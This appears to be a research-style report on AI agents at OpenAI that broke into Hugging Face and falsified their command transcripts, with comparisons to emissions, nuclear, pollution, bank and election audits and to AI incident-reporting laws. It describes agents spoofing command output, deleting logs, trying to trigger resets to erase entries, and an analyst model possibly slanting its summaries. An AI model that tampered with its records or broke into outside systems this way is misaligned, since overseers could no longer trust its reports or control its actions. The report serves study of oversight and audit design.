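The first method to spread, on 9 July, put invented text in front of a command's real result. By 11 July, agents could replace the whole result, and later that day they could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".

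All the falsified entries the investigators found were small experiments like this one and easy to spot. The investigators found no transcript in which an agent used the technique to fake a convincing capture of the flag. The techniques also required preparations that remained visible in the transcript. However, the AI model that searched the transcripts missed some cases, including one by the agent that started the board, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%.

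Adding false entries couldn't help an agent whose transcript already showed the computed flag. Such agents aimed to change earlier entries, and some edited or deleted the logs they could reach. But a separate system had recorded the transcripts that OpenAI kept, so these edits didn't change them, as the agents usually suspected. The investigators saw no successful change to an earlier entry up to 13 July.

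They couldn't rule one out, for two reasons. System resets sometimes erased an agent's recent entries, and some agents tried to trigger a reset to erase theirs. The investigators saw no evidence that any attempt worked, but a successful one would have erased some of the evidence. The agents also gained wider access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, when the period under investigation had ended.

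The two reports differ on how far the falsification reached. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of commands affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues say that agents altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they expect that a scorer would have read them too. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts. The outside finding is more specific because it includes a count and an example. OpenAI knows more about its own logging, but its statement covers only the attempts it observed.

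### How the investigators established the facts

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and the transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers and spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

OpenAI had planned only the first visit. It supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack, though OpenAI later traced six. For the third visit, they had a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that used the board. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them and found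 the probable author of six more.

On the third visit, the investigators discovered from the additional transcripts that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended after two days, it would have reported that many agents were interested in altering their transcripts but that none had done so.

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The investigators delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which people could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

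The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no specific lie in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed one, and they say they can't rule out deliberate deception.

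A second AI model from another company would have been a more independent reader, but it would still have read the same transcripts.

### Which findings the agents could have altered

The agents could write to most of the evidence, directly or through the commands they ran. That weakens some findings much more than others.

| Finding | Main evidence | Could the agents have altered it? |
|---|---|---|
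| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Separate investigations by the two companies | Some of the logs, but not the actions of Hugging Face's staff |
| The scorer did not read transcripts | OpenAI's account of its own setup | No |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | The board and the transcripts, compared with each other | In part |
| At least 96 transcripts contain false entries | Mismatches and preparations visible in the transcripts | Yes, but mainly by hiding further cases |
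| No agent changed an earlier entry | The absence of any trace | Yes |
| The main motive was to understand the scorer | The agents' written reasoning | Yes, because they wrote it |

The first finding has the best support. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that the agents had used, both in its own investigation. It had also replaced two of the credentials before OpenAI found them among the agents' files. The agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and might have changed some logs there, but they couldn't undo its staff's decision to replace those credentials. The agents couldn't have tampered with the second finding either, but it depends on OpenAI having described its scorer correctly.

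The message board is less reliable evidence because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a week after agents had obtained administrator credentials for the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and they think it unlikely that anyone materially altered the board. Matching messages to transcripts confirms that agents wrote them, but it can't reveal a message that had disappeared from both records.

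Signs of falsification are good evidence that an agent falsified something, but their absence is weak evidence that no agent did, since successful tampering might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues reply that the crude tests they saw are far from tampering that erases all evidence of itself, and that if agents had progressed from one to the other, some intermediate attempts should be visible. This argument is sensible for these agents, which practised in full view, but it would be weaker for a more capable agent that needed less practice.

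### Transcripts as untrusted input

Writing for METR, Rein (2026) draws on this and similar incidents in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*. Rein argues that anyone treating AI systems as potential adversaries should consider their transcripts, reasoning and other outputs untrusted input, a computer security term for data that someone may have crafted to mislead the recipient. Rein adds that the systems that record and display this material should count as security-critical infrastructure and get the kind of protection that companies give their passwords.

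The payment company would therefore have to treat its agent's transcript much like the agent's final report. If the transcript shows that the agent ran the tests, the company would want confirmation from a system that the agent can't reach. It would also have to protect the programs that store the transcript and display it to the engineer.

Making stored transcripts hard to change does not protect against entries that were false when the system recorded them. The agents at OpenAI created false entries, but investigators saw no successful changes to existing ones. Storage that resists editing would therefore have stopped only the kind of tampering that apparently failed.

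The agents had a similar problem with their own messages. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. The commentary *The agents used better integrity primitives* notes that the agents built such protections only after something had gone wrong. Wijk and colleagues counted 429 signed messages from 19 agents. A signature shows who wrote a message and that nobody has changed it since, but the message can still be false. Signatures also protect only readers who check them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

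Rein notes that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that the recent incidents left many traces in reasoning and logs. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, and the agents had not tried to falsify their written reasoning.

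### What one case can establish

The incident shows that agents can falsify the records of a real test unprompted, but not how often they do. The investigators' transcripts came from agents that had used the message board or taken part in the break-in, so the 7% doesn't apply to all the agents OpenAI launched. If there were 20,000 agents and none outside the transcripts falsified anything, the share would be about 0.5%.

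The 96 transcripts also can't be counted as 96 independent decisions to tamper, because a few agents developed the techniques and published them on the board, and dozens of others tried them. If the agents had really been isolated, each would have had to discover a technique for itself.

The incident combined several unusual conditions, including the impossible tasks, the shared board, a very persistent model and the belief about the scorer. Separating their effects would require rerunning the tests with one condition changed at a time. In similar preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. Those experiments measured break-ins, so the rate of falsified transcripts might have changed by a different amount. The outside investigators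 couldn't run such tests on the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, the period that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives. The dates excluded the earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or how well OpenAI had responded.

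OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some technical and numerical details. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment apart from the computing credits. They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, which influenced some of their judgements about drafting and redaction.

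Readers on LessWrong criticised these terms more than the investigators' work. One reader called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and objected that the investigators had relied on a model involved in the attack. Another argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Others replied that OpenAI had invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the evidence, and that the result was much better than a report from the company alone.

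The report shows some independence, despite the claim that it has none, because it contradicts OpenAI's own report on both the falsified transcripts and the agents' main motive. It also includes some of the agents' reasoning, while the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's report for including almost none. The criticism of the dates is harder to answer, because no outsider has examined the transcripts from after 13 July, when the agents had gained wider access to OpenAI's systems and had their best opportunity to alter the stored records.

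METR wants broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, outside researchers would need to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner.

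## How other fields audit parties who can alter the evidence

Like the outside investigators at OpenAI, regulators in other fields start from evidence that the audited party holds or can influence, and some have worked on the problem for decades. They audit carmakers, states with nuclear plants, polluting factories, companies that report their own bank balances, and voting machines.

### Testing cars on the road

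Carmakers must certify to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that their cars meet emission limits, and every car sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a notice from California's air regulator, CARB. The certificate depended on a laboratory test in which a car on rollers follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust.

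EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen's software turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The company therefore had no need to tamper with the test instruments. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not reflect what the cars emitted when customers drove them.

The evidence against Volkswagen came from a small study, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported driving three diesel cars on five routes in California with a portable instrument connected to the exhaust. They did not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The table compares their nitrogen oxide emissions with the US limit.

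| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C (another make) | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route | Not tested |

Thompson and colleagues checked the obvious innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. When the portable instrument and the laboratory's equipment measured car B at the same time, their nitrogen oxide figures agreed to within about 10%. The engines were already warm when the road tests started, which should have lowered the readings. Cleaning cycles in car A's soot filter raised its emissions by only 19% to 90%, far too little to explain a fifteenfold excess.

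The choice of route mattered too. On a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, car B averaged six times the limit but stayed below it on flat highway with cruise control on. The car would have passed a road test confined to those conditions.

The study did not find the software and limited its conclusions to the three cars, but it raised questions that led the regulators to the software, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to certify its 2016 diesel models until it could explain the readings. By then, the software was in nearly half a million cars in the United States, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service. The regulators treated an unexplained gap between two measurements as a reason to withhold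 the certificate, so they didn't have to prove how Volkswagen had cheated.

Volkswagen's software was an extreme case of a wider problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2017), which had commissioned the West Virginia study, reported that laboratory-certified diesel cars and vans in 11 major markets emitted on average 2.3 times the nitrogen oxide limits in real driving. Even without illegal software, an engine tuned for one fixed pattern of speeds can meet the limit there and exceed it elsewhere.

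Before the scandal, a European Commission group was already preparing to add an on-road test to the approval process (ICCT, 2014). Since September 2017, new models have had to pass both the laboratory test and a drive on public roads with a portable instrument on board. The rules allow on-road emissions up to the laboratory limit multiplied by a "conformity factor". The diesel limit for nitrogen oxides is 80 mg/km. The factor started at 2.1, which allowed 168 mg/km, then fell to 1.43 for new models in 2020 and 1.1 in 2023, which allows 88 mg/km.

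Part of this allowance covers the error of portable instruments. The 10% disagreement in West Virginia's comparison, which tested only one car, suggests that the first factor was mostly a concession to manufacturers. It would still have been strict enough to catch Volkswagen, because Car B's best result on the five routes was about five times the US limit, or roughly 215 mg/km.

Roadside measurements have since found much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under the on-road test than from earlier cars that met the same laboratory limit. Because this compares different generations of cars, other improvements may account for some of the difference. The European test also sets bounds on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a car can still emit more outside them. EPA instead told carmakers, a week after it accused Volkswagen, that it might test any car under ordinary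 driving conditions, and it did not publish the driving patterns it would use.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Under safeguards agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The state and its plant operators keep the accounts, control the buildings and admit the inspectors. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, they could hide a diversion by falsifying records, tampering with seals and cameras, replacing the missing material with dummy fuel, borrowing material from another plant for an inspection, or obstructing the inspectors.

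The criterion starts with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into weapon parts, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These times help determine how often inspectors visit, because they need to detect a diversion before the state has a weapon.

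Inspectors then calculate a material balance. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and subtract the stock at the end. The remainder is called material unaccounted for. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 104 kg, then 6 kg is unaccounted for.

Any remainder in a store of countable items is a sign of a problem, but a plant that handles liquids and powders normally has one because every measurement has some error. The glossary gives an expected standard deviation of 1% for plutonium reprocessing. On a throughput of 800 kg that would be about 8 kg, so a missing 6 kg is unremarkable, even though 8 kg is a significant quantity.

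If the agency accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, it can raise the alarm in this plant only when the accounts show more than about 18.6 kg missing. If the operator removes 8 kg, the alarm sounds only 9% of the time. To catch that diversion 95% of the time, the agency would need a standard deviation of about 2 kg. The operator of a large plant can therefore take a bomb's worth of plutonium without falsifying anything, because the loss can fall within the measurement error.

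The operator's other option is to remove the plutonium and leave the records as they were. The balance then looks perfect, because the operator's figure for the final stock includes material that is gone. The only way to detect this is to measure the containers and compare the results with the records. The glossary gives a formula for how many to measure:

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*))

*N* is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and *D* is the smallest number of containers the operator would have to empty to get a significant quantity. If 200 containers hold 2 kg each, the operator has to empty four. To keep the chance of a miss to 10%, the inspectors have to measure 88 containers.

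The operator could respond by taking 40 g from every container. Every container sampled would then be short, but only an instrument that can detect a 2% shortfall would show it. Inspectors therefore divide the sample, measuring many containers crudely for large shortfalls and a few precisely for small ones.

Between visits, the agency relies on seals, cameras and unattended instruments. Each piece of evidence has its own weakness.

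| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Material balance | Whether the recorded amounts add up | Small losses, and records that are false throughout |
| Measured samples | Whether the sampled containers match the records | Losses too small for the instrument, and material outside the records |
| Seals | Whether anyone opened a closure | A hole elsewhere in the container |
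| Authenticated instruments | That the data are genuine and come from that instrument | Activity outside the instrument's view |
| Environmental samples | That someone handled a certain material at a site | How much material there was |

An inspector who checks a seal also has to check the container and how the seal is attached. Electronic seals log every opening and protect the log with cryptography. If someone compromises a security-critical part of an instrument, the agency can no longer use the instrument's readings as independent measurements, so they are void in the terms used for AI tests.

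Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for traces that the operator may not know about or be able to remove. They wipe surfaces with ultraclean cloth, and laboratories analyse single particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The composition of these particles can reveal past work with uranium or plutonium. The inspectors work in pairs and first wipe their own hands and clothes, so that they can tell later whether they brought a particle in with them.

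Inspectors don't reach a verdict from any single item on this list. A broken seal doesn't prove that material is missing, since people break seals by accident and in emergencies. According to the glossary, measuring the nuclear material itself ultimately resolves an anomaly in a seal or camera record. Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything at every visit, but when they fail, inspectors remeasure the material.

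Measuring declared material misses material that the state never declared. In the early 1990s, the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in some states forced the agency to change its criterion. It had focused on whether all the declared material was there, and it now also checks whether the declaration is complete. A 1997 model agreement, the additional protocol, gives it more information and access to do so. To conclude that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, the agency must find no sign of diversion, of undeclared production at declared sites, or of undeclared material anywhere in the country.

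The agency often declines to go that far. For 2024, the IAEA drew the full conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. For 61 others, it could vouch only for the declared material. IAEA (2025) reports that the agency can no longer draw any conclusion for some states with little nuclear material, because they have kept an outdated protocol that limits its checks. Ukraine did not get the full conclusion for 2025 because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of its material, according to an EU statement to the agency's board. The inspectors found no sign of a weapons programme there, and they withheld the conclusion without accusing anyone. An evaluator can do the same when an AI system's logs are missing for an innocent reason.

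Nobody can calculate how often the system wrongly clears a state, because a successful diversion would not appear in the statistics. The glossary does not claim absolute assurance and treats the deterrent effect as essentially impossible to quantify.

### Rechecking the auditors in Gujarat

Error rates are easier to measure when someone can recheck the audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) rechecked audits in a randomised experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a more lenient one next time. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant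 cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 factories, and chance decided which half got a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within ten days.
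- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The pollution limits stayed the same. Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also remeasured pollution at factories under the old system, where the auditors weren't expecting it.

| Readings | Old system | New system |
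|---|---|---|
| Audited dust and soot readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| The same, when the colleges remeasured | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limits | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust and soot, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, a sign that some were made up. Auditors reported such readings even for some very clean factories, perhaps because making up a number costs less than taking a measurement.

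Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the bonus was not randomised separately.

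Honest reports also led factories to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the comparison group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

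Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report, and they made nearly all of the reductions. A factory slightly over the limit had little reason to clean up even when the regulator knew how much it polluted.

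The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have started to collude with the auditors. Under the reform, auditors and factories still arranged audit dates in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly on the day. The unannounced visits only partly solved this problem.

### Asking the bank directly

A company's auditors want to know whether the cash in its accounts exists. The company can forge any statements, letters and screenshots it shows them, so the auditors write to the bank and ask. This letter, called a confirmation request, is only useful if the company can't intercept it, redirect it or answer it.

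ISA 505, the international standard on external confirmations, requires auditors to keep control of the whole exchange. They decide what to ask, choose whom to ask, send the request themselves and have the reply come straight back to them. If they doubt that a reply is reliable, they must obtain more evidence. The standard governs how auditors carry out confirmations, but it doesn't by itself require one for every bank balance.

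The US standard, AS 2310, is stricter about cash. Under the current version, which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, auditors should confirm cash with the third parties that hold it, or get equally good evidence by directly accessing records that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. A bank website may qualify if the auditors open it themselves, but a screenshot from the company does not.

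Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 because €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, did not exist. The money was supposed to be in trustee-managed accounts in Asia. The *Financial Times* reported that the company's auditor, EY, failed for three years to ask a bank in Singapore directly about the accounts there, and relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. Wirecard then said that the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. Both banks told EY that the papers showing the accounts were false, and within days Wirecard filed for insolvency.

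EY described the Wirecard affair as an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years. ISA 505 was already in force at the time, so the failure to insist on it mattered more than any gap in the rules. That failure was easy to overlook because a trustee, like a bank, is formally a third party. But Wirecard's management dealt with the trustee, and the auditors' evidence passed through both.

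Direct confirmation can also fail, because a corrupt bank employee could answer the auditor's letter. One of the Philippine banks suspended an employee whose signature appeared on a false document. The revised US standard is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents such cases, and no experiment like the one in Gujarat has measured how often confirmation catches a false balance.

In the payment server case, the same rule would require the company to read the bank's ledger through the company's own login. If the agent fetches the ledger and pastes it into its report, the evidence has passed through the agent, even though the report gives the bank as the source.

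### Elections that don't depend on the software

Anyone who can change the software in a voting machine may be able to change the result without leaving a trace. Testing the machine beforehand gives limited protection, because the software could recognise the test, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests.

In 2006, the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST proposed that officials stop relying on voting software being correct. They called a voting system "software-independent" if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in an election outcome. A machine that scans paper ballots meets this requirement if voters had a chance to check the paper, because people can recount it, but a touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory does not.

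The definition requires only that a wrong result be detectable, so someone still has to check the result, and a full hand count is slow and expensive. A risk-limiting audit examines a random sample of ballots until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won. If that evidence never appears, officials count every ballot by hand, and the hand count determines the winner. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a reported winner who actually lost.

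Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the machines report 52,000 votes for one candidate and 48,000 for the other. The machines also store a record of how they read each ballot. Officials fix these records, check that they add up to the reported totals, and only then draw ballots at random and compare each one with its record. The calculation for a risk limit of 5% goes as follows:

1. The reported margin is 4,000 votes. Each ballot misread in the winner's favour can inflate the margin by at most two votes, by turning a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner.
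2. If the reported winner did not really win, at least 2,000 records must therefore be wrong, which is 2% of the total.
3. The chance that *n* randomly drawn ballots include none of the wrong ones is at most 0.98^*n*.
4. This falls below 5% at *n* = 149.

If the margin is 4%, officials can stop after checking 149 ballots, provided all of them match their records. The number depends on the margin and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. With a margin of 1%, they would need 598 ballots. The methods used in practice allow for a few harmless mismatches and need slightly larger samples.

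Without a record for each ballot, officials can only check whether the sample favours the reported winner. A common method of doing this needs about 3,800 ballots on average, with the same 4% margin and risk limit. Individual records reduce that number by a factor of about 25 because the machine has already produced 100,000 separate claims that anyone can check. The records must be fixed before officials draw the sample. Otherwise, someone could see which ballots were drawn and correct only those records.

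Georgia audited its 2020 presidential election by counting all of its roughly five million ballots by hand, because the margin was too small for sampling to save much work. The count found several thousand ballots that counties had missed and confirmed the winner.

The method works only if the paper ballots are correct. Officials have to guard them, and voters have to check any ballot that a machine prints for them. University of Michigan researchers ran a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. When nobody prompted participants to check their ballots, only about 7% told a poll worker that something was wrong. An audit of such ballots would treat the altered votes as correct.

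### What carries over to AI systems

The most reusable parts of these practices don't depend on who is cheating or why. An election audit works the same way whether a hacker or a programming error altered the count, or nothing did. An evaluator could ask an AI agent to list its claims separately ("I repaired server 14, and it has made no duplicate charges since"), store the list where the agent can't edit it, and only then choose which claims to check. A single statement that all the repairs succeeded gives the evaluator much less to check at random.

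But all of these checks need evidence that the audited party can't easily alter. Auditors can measure exhaust gas, weigh plutonium, recount paper ballots, and compare a payment company's accounts with the bank's ledger. Much of the work that companies give AI systems leaves no comparable evidence. If an agent writes a research summary or reviews code for security flaws, there may be no outside record of whether the work is good, and the evaluator must rely on the judgement of a person or another model.

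The sample sizes also depend on knowing the smallest amount of cheating that would matter. Nuclear inspectors look for 8 kg of missing plutonium, and election officials look for enough wrong records to change the winner. Some harms from AI systems have no such minimum. Suppose an agent writes 200 programs and a single hidden backdoor would be a disaster. In the inspectors' formula, *D* is then 1, and evaluators would have to check 180 of the 200 programs for a 90% chance of catching the backdoor.

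AI agents can also act faster than the parties audited in other fields. Colleges in Gujarat could return ten days after an audit and still find much the same pollution, and 16 months passed between the West Virginia report and EPA's accusation against Volkswagen. The attack on Hugging Face drew in hundreds of agents in about a day. Checks at the pace of human institutions could establish what such agents did but would come too late to stop them. Nuclear inspectors base the interval between checks on the time needed to do harm, which for some agents would mean a check every few minutes.

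AI evaluators can copy the system they are testing, which is a great advantage. AISI could return Mythos 5 to the middle of its attack and change one fact at a time, but nobody can return a government to an earlier point to see what it does without inspectors. Cars are the nearest equivalent among the older cases, because hundreds of thousands of them ran the same software, so testing two exposed a problem in many. However, copies also share faults, so a model that evades one check may evade it in every copy, whereas a nuclear inspector who misses something in one country has not necessarily missed it in the others.

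Penalties transfer least well to AI systems. Factories in Gujarat cut pollution because they expected fines or closure, and auditors reported honestly partly because their income depended on it. An AI system has no income to lose, and although developers can penalise it in training, training against a detector may produce a system that avoids the detector, as happened with the apple-collecting agent. People also learn to evade inspectors, but they rarely get thousands of rapid attempts with a score after each one.

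AI developers and the firms that test their systems do fear fines and lost business. The Gujarat experiment applies almost directly to them, because a developer often decides who evaluates its model, what the evaluators may see and what they may publish. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, needed OpenAI's approval. A regulator could assign evaluators to developers at random, pay them from a common fund and have a second team repeat a fifth of their tests without warning. The Gujarat results can't show how well this would work for AI, where few organisations have the skill to test models and the second team would need the same access to the model as the first.

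## How reporting rules define an incident that a system may hide

Regulators usually hear about an incident at an AI company only if the company reports it, and the duty to report generally begins when the company finds out. Suppose a law gives the payment company 15 days from discovery to report that its agent has edited the dashboard. If the agent makes the edit on 1 March and an engineer notices on 1 June, the report is due on 16 June. If nobody notices, the 15 days never start, so the company doesn't break the law even if its customers keep paying twice.

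### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
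- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The first three depend on harm and the fourth on behaviour. The fourth applies only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The law's threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

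The exception for evaluations makes sense because developers deliberately build tests that tempt models to deceive, and without the exception the most thorough testers would file the most reports. It is also fairly narrow. It would probably not cover the transcripts that agents falsified in ExploitGym, because OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure hacking ability. But OpenAI would still have had to judge whether those crude experiments demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

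A developer must report an incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model completely subverts the monitoring, its developer will not discover the incident and so cannot report it. The fourth category can therefore include only deception that failed or came to light later.

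No developer has had to report under New York's RAISE Act yet, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned the act with California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

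New York allows only 72 hours for a report, but when that period starts matters as much as its length. It starts when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that an incident occurred, as quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). Suppose a developer finds a suspicious transcript on 1 March and concludes on 21 March that it shows a critical safety incident. New York's deadline is then 24 March. California's deadline, 15 days after discovery, is 16 March if discovery means finding the transcript, and 5 April if it means recognising what the transcript shows. On the first reading, New York's deadline falls eight days after California's, even though New York allows less time.

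The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also started the reporting period when a developer learned facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. This gives developers less reason to delay reaching a conclusion, but someone still has to notice the facts.

According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, a New York report has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list doesn't include when or how the developer found the incident, so the state can't tell a developer that notices problems within an hour from one that takes a year.

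### Europe and the OECD

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay.

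The EU's code of practice for these models, a voluntary way of showing compliance, sets reporting deadlines. A developer that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The cybersecurity category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, so the code covers some behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

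These periods start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. In the Hugging Face case, the five days would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025 to make reports from different countries comparable. Its 29 criteria describe the incident, the harm and the system involved. The framework builds on the OECD's earlier definitions, which distinguish an AI incident, where harm has occurred, from an AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to harm.

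| Rule | What it rests on | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm, plus one kind of deceptive behaviour | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely as in California | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act with the code of practice | Mainly harm | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 to 15 days |
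| OECD framework (voluntary) | Harm, or a plausible route to it | No clock | None |

The US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have since proposed a definition based on behaviour alone. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is a voluntary guide for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a "control incident" as any case where an agent, without being told to, does something significant that breaches its operator's explicit or implied limits. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed the agent to take.

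Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office may accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting. If the office accepted a standard that used this definition, developers there could end up reporting incidents based on how a system behaved instead of the harm it caused.

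### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

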